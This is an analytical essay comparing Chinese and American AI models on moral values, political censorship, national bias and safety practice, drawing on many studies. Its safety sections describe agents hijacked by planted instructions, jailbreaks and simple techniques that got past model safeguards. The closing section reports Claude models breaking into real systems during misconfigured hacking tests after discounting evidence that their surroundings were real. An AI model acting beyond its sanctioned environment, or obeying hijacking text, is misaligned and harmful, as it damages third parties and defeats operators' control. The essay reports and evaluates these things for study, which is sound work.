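All 20 models answered more like the American respondents than like the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey items, the models' similarity to Americans was on average 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents. This gap was only 0.03 larger for American models (about 0.315) than for Chinese ones (about 0.285). On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the developer's country had no detectable effect. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling a model that it was from China, moved the answers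 slightly towards those of Chinese people.

Much of the models' tilt toward American values came from a few subjects. The models and American respondents gave very high ratings to statements about care, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. The models and the Americans were also more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents, and less accepting of corporal punishment. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, the opposite of what we would expect if models reflected the values of their developers' countries.

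"American" is a loose label for these answers, which lean liberal and which many Americans would disagree with. Haslett and colleagues also used only 19 of the survey's 290 items, and they left out the questions about political regimes because the survey had no Chinese answers to compare. The main survey analysis excludes five models that repeatedly refused some items, such as the one on abortion. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Since the questionnaire barely identifies a Chinese pattern in people, it is weak evidence about whether a model has one.

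The larger study *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models from five countries a different questionnaire, Smartvote, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. Compared with 184 members of the Swiss parliament, all the models clustered to the left of centre, and they agreed with each other more than politicians from the same party do. The developer's country again made no detectable difference (p = 0.872).

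*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. It prompts each model in its "native" language and scores it on Hofstede's dimensions, which compare national cultures on traits such as individualism and indulgence. The combined results of the two Chinese models closely matched Chinese culture, but the models differed from each other, and DeepSeek was the most indulgent model tested, which doesn't fit the usual picture of China. The paper suggests that the two models capture "different, yet equally valid, perspectives of Chinese culture". That may be true, but such a flexible explanation could fit almost any result. The paper also tested only two models per country, so its evidence is weaker than that from the studies of 20 and 66 models.

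### Questions about Chinese politics

The similarity disappears when the questions are about subjects the Chinese government censors. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually repeating each question 100 times. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events that censors had removed from social media.

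When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused far more often:

| Model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models | 0–2.8% |

The Chinese models also gave completely wrong answers more often, at rates of about 8–22%, compared with 6–10% for the American models that the researchers checked, though the ranges overlap. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Errors are weaker evidence of censorship than refusals, because a model may not know the answer.

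Pan and Xu also checked whether the Chinese models were just less capable or more cautious in general. Thirty of the questions concerned less sensitive subjects that people in China can discuss publicly, and on these the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. They also found that models refused more often when prompted in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, so a user can't avoid most of the refusals by switching to English.

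The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before China's content rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused least often of the four Chinese models. This is consistent with the rules having caused the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain the difference. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation was the cause.

Most of these models date from 2023, which is very old for this field. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, then changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests when they were set in China, 24% when they were set in a foreign democracy, and 29% when they were set in an invented place. For example,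 Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but declined the same request with Chinese city names.

Each model is compared with itself, so general caution can't explain the gap. Four American models showed a smaller gap, refusing 23% of the requests about China and almost none of the others. They may have refused because a petition organiser in China would be in danger, though the experiment doesn't test this.

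The Chinese models' refusals also resemble Chinese censorship. Earlier research found that Chinese censors tolerate a fair amount of criticism but suppress attempts to organise people. The models refused 60% of requests for help with organising, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people even when the aim was to support a government. But they were less selective than the censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone.

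A simple count of refusals would have missed much of this. Liu and colleagues compared how often models refused harmful political requests and other harmful requests. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and 17 of them give a difference at least that large, so the result could easily be chance (p = 0.243). The difference disappeared when the researchers left out the two most permissive American models.

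The Chinese models' responses also varied with the language used. They usually refused outright in English, but in Chinese, 23% of their political answers were deflections, such as advice to use official channels, compared with 2% in English. An audit that counts only outright refusals would therefore make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they are.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with political influence operations, includes even newer models. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those critical of China. Kimi K3's compliance was 64 points lower on the China-critical requests than on the harmless ones. Claude Opus 5 complied with more of the China-critical requests (83%) than the harmless ones (70%). Ten of the 19 models showed drops of less than 10 points. Censorship could therefore raise a model's score on a safety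 test that rewards refusals.

The similar moral answers and the different political ones are compatible because the studies covered different subjects. Haslett and colleagues had to leave out questions about political regimes, while Pan and Xu asked about little except Chinese politics. Chinese regulators test whether a model avoids politically sensitive subjects, and they have much less reason to care how it answers questions about casual sex. A developer can satisfy them without changing most of a model's answers to general moral questions. Chinese origin seems to have a large effect on a model's answers about subjects the state polices and a small effect on its answers about most others.

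### Restrictions in the weights and in the service

Foreign users who run an open-weight model themselves avoid any filter on the developer's online service, but the model still has the restrictions trained into it.

Some of the restrictions come from the service hosting the model rather than the model itself. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, used a content filter to block 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts in *InfoOps Bench*. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much a model's answers differ from those of a panel of mostly Western models. DeepSeek-R1 stood out from the panel on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects but not on 100 about American politics. A copy hosted on Amazon's cloud didn't stand out on either set.

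Other evidence suggests that the cause is in the models' weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to other models trained on its outputs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a "Chinese government alignment" feature, a recurring pattern of internal activity, in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

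*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 646 subjects that Chinese authorities had censored. The service returned an error or a blank reply for only 12. On another 72, about 11%, the reasoning mentioned the subject but the answer contained none of its key terms. This never happened with 20 subjects unrelated to China. Counting key terms is a rough method, since an answer can discuss a subject in other words. Even so, the model evidently had some information about these subjects and left it out.

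A foreign company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers will therefore avoid some of the censorship but probably not all of it. It should test its own copy, because results from tests on the developer's website may not apply.

### Taking sides between countries

Models can also favour a country without refusing any requests. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) looked for this kind of bias without asking models for their opinions. The study had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model rate, in a new conversation, how favourable its own description was.

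The ratings varied with both the prompt language and the developer's region. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did, and rated Chinese, Soviet and North Korean leaders less favorably. Both the language and the developer differ in this comparison, so it overstates the effect of the developer's origin alone.

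Models from the same country also differed clearly. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok preferred people associated with national sovereignty. Baidu's model was more favourable to China and Russia than Alibaba's Qwen was, perhaps because Baidu focuses on the Chinese market and Alibaba wants customers abroad. The word "creators" in the paper's title is therefore more accurate if it covers companies as well as countries, though Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify the causes of the differences.

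In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested the causes more directly by comparing seven models before and after post-training. They wrote short stories about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and the defenders shoot it down. Each model had to choose, in separate questions, which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and their order, and kept the stories for which models tended to answer the two questions consistently.

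The results are log-odds. If a model gives probability *P* to China and *Q* to the other country, the log-odds are ln(*P*/*Q*). Zero means no preference, and each additional point multiplies the odds in China's favour by about 2.7. Before post-training, Qwen scored −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Afterwards it scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

No other Chinese model came close to Qwen's score:

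| Model (developer) | Before post-training | After | After, when the model reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.38 |

Post-training moved three of the Chinese models, Qwen, Baichuan and GLM, towards China and moved the fourth, Yi, slightly away from it. It moved all three Western models, made by Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, away from China. Bladon and Bent therefore count six of the seven models as shifting towards their maker's side. If each shift were a coin toss, the chance of a result at least this lopsided in either direction would be 12.5% (p = 0.125). A test that also accounted for the size of the shifts gave stronger evidence (p = 0.032).

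"Their maker's side" overstates the Western results, because moving against China isn't the same as favouring the maker's own country. The French model leaned against France when prompted in English and favoured it only when prompted in French. Its English scores are unreliable, though, because it gave most of its probability to words other than the two permitted answers.

The models had only 7–9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and the effect on Qwen weakened when the prompt changed. When the researchers asked Qwen to explain its reasoning first, its score dropped from +2.91 to +0.84 (odds of about 2.3 to 1), and its final choices were split almost evenly. Instructing it to be neutral removed roughly half of the original preference. The stories excluded Taiwan, Tiananmen and other subjects on which Chinese models are probably most partisan, so the experiment may underestimate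 their bias on those subjects.

*We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested newer models less directly. It asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of an unnamed "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour", so each model had to guess the country. The four Chinese models made very similar guesses, but GPT-5's guesses were closer to theirs than to those of the other American models. Russian was the most common choice, and no model defaulted to its own developer's language. The study was exploratory, and guessing "Russian" when a Ukrainian mentions an enemy may reflect knowledge of the war rather than a model's values.

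### The dispute over training data and post-training

Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training creates national bias. Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) that governments already influence models through the training data. The disagreement affects who is responsible for the bias, because a company chooses its post-training, but a government can fill the web with its own message without contacting the company.

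Waight and colleagues first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text used to train models, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found close matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so filtering out official websites would miss most of them.

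The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open-weight American model, on additional documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model to almost 80% of questions about China asked in Chinese. Other Chinese news and ordinary Chinese web pages had smaller effects. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy. They gave every version ordinary English-language post-training afterwards, which didn't erase the difference.

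Commercial American models showed a similar pattern. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese-language and English-language answers to the same questions about China, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance. The pattern also appeared in GPT-4o and Claude Opus, and with questions from real users.

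Finally, the team looked at 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. If a country had little press freedom, American models tended to be more favourable to its government in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and people in such countries may write about their governments differently for other reasons. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the commercial models trained on. But the Llama experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work.

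The dispute is partly about different kinds of behaviour. Post-training and filters are the better explanation for refusals and omissions. DeepSeek-R1 often mentioned a subject in its reasoning and then left it out of its answer, which missing training data wouldn't explain. When Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to classify requests instead of carrying them out, three did so without refusing and correctly labelled 95% of the purely critical requests as not involving organising. Those three could distinguish criticism from organising, even though their refusals didn't consistently follow that distinction.

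Training data better explains why American models take a more favourable tone in Chinese. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to make their models praise the Chinese government, let alone only in Chinese.

Bladon and Bent's results also partly support the data explanation. Switching from English to Chinese moved all seven models towards China *before* post-training, by 0.06 to 0.81 points. These shifts are much smaller than Qwen's change after post-training, and the translations may have contributed, since the researchers had Claude write the Chinese versions in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency. Even so, the claim that the bias comes from "the humans, not the data" is too strong.

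Testing a model before post-training is also difficult, because it might have learned a preference that multiple-choice questions don't yet reveal. Bladon and Bent accept that post-training might sometimes expose a bias rather than create it. They also can't tell whether Alibaba intended its model to favour China or whether this was a side effect of training for something else.

Better evidence could come from fully open models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examines three models with open training data, including OLMo 3, whose developers also released its post-training data and intermediate versions. Researchers can measure a bias at each stage of such a model's training and check which documents the model was trained on just before the bias changed. No Chinese developer in these studies, and no leading American developer, has published enough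 to allow the same test.

### Why the models' general values are similar

Shared training data is one likely cause. About half of the text in Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, is in English. A Chinese developer that wants a capable model needs as much text as it can get, so it trains on many of the same pages as its American competitors.

Chinese developers may also train on the outputs of American models. This practice, called distillation, lets a company build a good model more cheaply by imitating a better one. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this, and a DeepSeek model has identified itself as GPT-4. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the new model might absorb the original's values along with its skills. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, though, because it doesn't explain where the American models got their values.

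A third possibility is that developers everywhere train for similar behaviour. They commonly want their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. A model that has learned to avoid harm will naturally agree with statements about caring for others, and the models differed most from Chinese respondents on these statements in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

Barmettler considers post-training the leading explanation, partly because Chinese and Western models gave similar answers to questions in German. That similarity is weak evidence against the data explanation, because Chinese and American developers probably train on many of the same German web pages, which would also make the answers similar.

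None of the studies measures how much each cause contributes, but this matters for policy. Anthropic wants to stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models, as part of its plan to extend the American lead. If distillation is a major reason why Chinese models have fairly liberal values, this policy could make future Chinese models less similar to American ones. Slowing a rival down might justify that, but advocates of the policy should count it as a disadvantage. If shared web data matters most, the policy would make little difference to the models' values.

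Chinese models could also influence Western ones. If DeepSeek-R1's censorship passes to models trained on its outputs, a Western company that uses those outputs to save money could end up with Chinese restrictions in its own models. Being based in the US wouldn't prevent this, just as it hasn't kept Chinese state media from influencing American models.

### How the choice of test changes the result

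Barmettler also gave leading models 48 real Swiss referendum proposals and asked them to vote. On the Smartvote questionnaire, the eight models that usually answered had agreed most with left-wing parties. On the referendums, most of them agreed more with centre and centre-right parties. Across the eight models, the average correlation between how far right a party was and how much a model agreed with it was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums.

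Some of the differences between models were unrelated to left-right politics. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones about equally often. Mistral's model voted similarly in German but voted yes on most of the questions it answered in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss languages on 98% of the votes, compared with only 50% for Mistral's model. Which company's model a Swiss voter uses could therefore matter more than the country the company comes from.

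*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Political Compass, a popular quiz, to five models in English, Spanish and French. All five stayed on the economic left in every language, but their scores shifted between languages, and some shifted much more than others. A small difference between a Chinese and an American model on a quiz like this could therefore come from the choice of language.

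Either side of the argument about nationality could choose questions that favor its view, using a moral questionnaire to show that Chinese and American models share the same values or questions about Tiananmen to show that they don't. The best comparisons change one detail and keep the rest of the question the same, as Liu and colleagues did with place names. But these comparisons are narrow, and a result about petitions doesn't show how a model would divide up an economy.

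### From survey answers to the aims of an autonomous system

The case for an American lead is about what an AGI would do with great power, which is very different from how a model rates divorce on a scale of 1 to 10. A survey only measures what a model writes when asked for its opinion. An autonomous system would pursue goals for days or months, with instructions, obstacles and chances to take shortcuts. Its aims would show in what it did when two goals conflicted or nobody was checking.

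In the Swiss study, the models' answers to the Smartvote questionnaire didn't predict which side they would take in the referendums, although with only eight models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Predicting how a more advanced system would behave in an unfamiliar situation would be much harder than predicting a simple vote. A model can also give admirable answers about care and fairness because training rewarded them, but pursue other goals when it acts. That would be a failure of technical alignment, and a questionnaire couldn't detect it in a model from either country.

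The surveys also leave out whose instructions a system would follow, which would probably matter most if alignment succeeded. Two models could have the same views on euthanasia while one obeyed a president and the other a general secretary. Their moral views would protect people only if the models disobeyed orders that conflicted with those views.

The experiments on Llama and Qwen suggest that developers can also change a model's values, and a state that controlled an AGI project could order much more thorough retraining. The liberal answers of today's Chinese models are therefore weak evidence about the values of a Chinese AGI. They also come from a period when the government has mostly cared about what chatbots say about politics. The current values of American models would likewise offer little protection if a future government could have those models retrained.

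## Safety tests and safety practices compared across countries

Technical alignment is easier to judge from how carefully developers test and safeguard their models, and from how the models behave on tasks, than from the models' answers to questionnaires. On average, American companies are ahead of Chinese ones on testing and safeguards, at least on paper. But in tests for deception and rule-breaking, models from the two countries fail in much the same ways.

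### Grades for nine companies

The most detailed comparison of safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition covers nine companies. Tegmark co-founded the institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, using model documentation, research papers, benchmarks, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about, from A (4 points) to F (0 points), and could weight the indicators within a domain freely. The institute averaged the grades in each domain, then averaged the domain scores.

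| Company | Country | Overall score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | No |

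The five American companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, roughly a C− and a D−. The French company Mistral came last, although the European Union regulates AI more than the United States does. xAI, an American company, scored below two of the three Chinese companies.

Country accounts for about 43% of the variance in the scores of the eight American and Chinese companies. The squared distances of the scores from their overall average of 1.39 add up to 4.72. If every company had scored exactly its country's average, the total would be 2.04, which is 43% of 4.72. The other 57% comes from differences between companies in the same country. Nearly all of that is among the American companies, whose scores run from 0.65 to 2.66, while the Chinese scores run only from 0.47 to 0.88.

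Eight companies are too few to prove much, though. Leaving out xAI raises the share of variance that country accounts for from 43% to 74%, so a single company can change the result substantially. Of the 56 possible groups of three companies, three average 0.74 or less, including the Chinese group. If nationality made no difference, a group of three would score this low by chance about 5% of the time, or 9% if we also count groups that score equally far above average.

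The companies aren't a random sample either. The institute wanted at least one from each leading AI continent, and it kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company no longer had a top-ten model at the time of selection. Moonshot, which makes the best Chinese model, isn't in the index. A company's rank can also change quickly without any change in its nationality. In about half a year, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

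Whether a company answered the survey predicts its score better than its nationality does. The five companies that answered took the top five places, and whether a company answered accounts for 54% of the variance in scores across the same eight companies. Their answers may have given the reviewers more to reward, or companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them.

### Where the gap is widest

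The average letter grades by domain show what the American companies do better:

| Domain | American average | Chinese average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

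These averages are rough, because a company can get an F without scoring exactly zero, but the gap clearly varies by domain. It is large where reviewers graded what companies test, plan and publish, and it almost disappears for current harms, the domain that includes the models' results on outside safety benchmarks. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results better than they had expected. American companies also lost marks in this domain for lawsuits over users' suicides, for military work, and for xAI's Grok, which people used to make sexualised images of real people, including minors.

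The large gaps do reflect real differences. All five American companies have published a safety framework, while none of the three Chinese companies has. A safety framework describes which dangerous abilities a company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also run structured tests for dangerous abilities and let some outsiders test models before release. Reviewers found little of this kind to assess at the Chinese companies.

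But the American frameworks have serious weaknesses. Most of their thresholds aren't numerical, so outsiders can't easily tell when a company has crossed one. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after staff had been using the model widely, so the risks of that early use went largely unassessed.

Companies are also loosening these frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approach a dangerous threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Here the rivalry pathway affects the companies with the best grades. The index doesn't show whether the companies mean Chinese or American competitors.

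Existential safety is the domain closest to the technical alignment of AGI, since it covers companies' plans and research for controlling systems at least as capable as people. The highest grade was a D+. Reviewers wrote that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy", and gave them credit mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers. The gap between the averages of 0.72 and zero is therefore between companies that have done useful research on an unsolved problem and companies that have published little about it.

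### The American government's tests

CAISI, part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its first major test of Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, according to NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

One test measured how often AI agents were hijacked, meaning that they obeyed instructions an outsider had planted in the material they were given instead of the user's instructions. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents running on American frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, which are very different levels of danger. NIST gives the actual rates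 for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

In its next two evaluations, CAISI tested the abilities and political censorship of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) and the abilities and running cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026). Neither evaluation covered hijacking or jailbreaks, so they are evidence about how far behind China is but not about how safe its models are.

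CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a fuller safety test in July 2026, and the model did much better than DeepSeek's models had. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked. When the testers used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten longer tasks that required it to build working attacks on software and were worded without any sign of bad intent. It also answered a larger number of sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the biology answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer would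 have counted against the model as much as a useful one.

Later that month CAISI and AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so a model that will help anyone who asks can already take over a small, badly defended network.

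Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is even more capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, but the security research firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks the firm tried.

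These tests show that people can misuse the leading Chinese models more easily than the leading American ones. But the Chinese models also differed greatly from each other. GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 at resisting hijacking and at refusing biology questions. Weak resistance to hijacking therefore looks more like a problem a company can work on than a national trait.

### What else differs besides nationality

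The Chinese models in these tests are nearly all open-weight, come from companies with less money than their American rivals, and are some months behind the American models. The testers are mostly American. Any of these facts could produce a gap that looks like an effect of nationality.

**Open weights.** When CAISI tested safeguards in GLM-5.2 and its rivals, the American models ran with their developers' extra filters. The Chinese models ran without any, as they would on a user's own servers. The test fairly compares what users can obtain, but it doesn't separate how well a company trained its model from whether the company still controls it. Anthropic would lose the same control if it published Claude's weights.

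American open-weight models offer a way to separate these effects, and one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was in the DeepSeek evaluation. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the American models complied with 5–12% of jailbroken requests. If gpt-oss was in that group, open weights can't explain why DeepSeek's figure was above 90%. More likely, OpenAI put more work into training its model to refuse.

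Whether to count open weights as a national difference or set them aside depends on the question. Chinese companies may publish weights partly because they are Chinese, for instance because foreign customers don't want to send data to servers in China. Someone deciding which models to allow in a hospital should therefore count open weights as a national difference. They are less relevant to whether a Chinese developer could align an AGI that it kept to itself.

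Safety staff, outside testers and monitoring systems are expensive, so a small company would probably do less safety work in any country. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Google DeepMind's English company alone received more than ten times as much for its research in 2024. But money doesn't guarantee a good score in the index. Alibaba is one of China's largest companies, and its score is almost identical to Z.ai's. xAI also scored poorly, though it isn't short of money.

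**Capability.** If weaker models are easier to trick, some of China's safety gap might just be a capability gap. The evidence is mixed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Every model failed at least once. Some failed far more often than others, but more capable models weren't consistently more secure. Attacks that worked on the most secure models also tended to work on less secure ones, but the reverse was rare.

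Capability also affects how much a failure matters. If two models refuse equally few requests for help with hacking, the one that hacks better is more dangerous. A Chinese developer with weak safeguards could therefore go from harmless to dangerous as its models catch up, even if its practices don't change.

An American official has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If the accusation is true, a comparison of Kimi with Claude partly compares Anthropic's work with an imitation of it.

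The safety index depends mostly on public documents. American companies write these for customers, investors and critics, while a Chinese company may do comparable work and report it only to a regulator. The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese law, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. Some indicators still favour Western companies, such as whether a company has reported to the G7 or signed an EU code of practice. Another indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Still, outsiders have no reason to credit a company for tests it keeps secret.

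The mission of CAISI, the American agency that tested DeepSeek's models, gives it a reason to choose tests that Chinese models fail. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official description of the agency under its new name, gives it the job of assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. When the DeepSeek results came out, before the name change, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

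CAISI's results can be right even though it is an American agency. It reported that GLM-5.2 withstood every known hijacking attack the agency tried, a result it could have left out if it only wanted to embarrass China. Working with Britain's AISI on Kimi K3 also made CAISI's findings more credible, although Britain is an American ally. A joint test by American and Chinese institutes would be more convincing to people in both countries.

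### Safety practice inside China

Chinese developers pay some attention to safety. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), signed voluntary safety commitments on matters such as testing and transparency. The following year, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a framework for managing extreme risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, which developers could use as a starting point for their own policies. But signing a general commitment is easy, and one of the index's reviewers dismissed such commitments as generic.

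On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher cited in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release, and took the delay as a sign of "more sophisticated" risk management.

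Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks while helping people fix bugs or teach security. Critics replied that such safeguards are harder to enforce once other people can download and alter the model, as the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen noted. Tests by Anthropic and by Irregular suggest the critics were right.

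In April, by contrast, Anthropic had given only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, a model with similar abilities. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai objects to this approach, arguing that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control advanced defensive tools and that small security teams and open-source maintainers need them too. Both positions have some merit, but only Anthropic's can be reversed if it turns out to be a mistake.

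The index's reviewers were most critical of Chinese companies' reliance on the state. They thought these companies' grades mostly reflected what the law requires, and described deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of extreme risks. A binding law would be better than voluntary promises, which American companies keep weakening, if it covered the right dangers. But China's pre-launch exam tests mainly for forbidden content and ordinary consumer harms, so a model could pass it while being willing to deceive its operators.

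Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also lack a published policy that protects whistleblowers. So do most American developers, since only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published one. But an American employee who goes to the press has protections that a Chinese employee lacks.

### Models that broke out of their tests

Most of the evidence so far concerns misuse, where a person wants to do harm and the model helps. This may not be a failure of technical alignment, because a model that helps everyone, including criminals, may be doing what it was told. The best-known failures of technical alignment in 2026 were not cases of misuse, and they happened at American companies.

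Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In each one, testers measuring a Claude model's hacking skills had told it that it was in a simulation. A configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet, and the models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions.

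Anthropic's staff made the first mistake, and a model that believes it is in a simulation has some excuse for attacking its targets. But a careful person who noticed signs that the targets were real would have stopped to ask, and developers want models to do the same.

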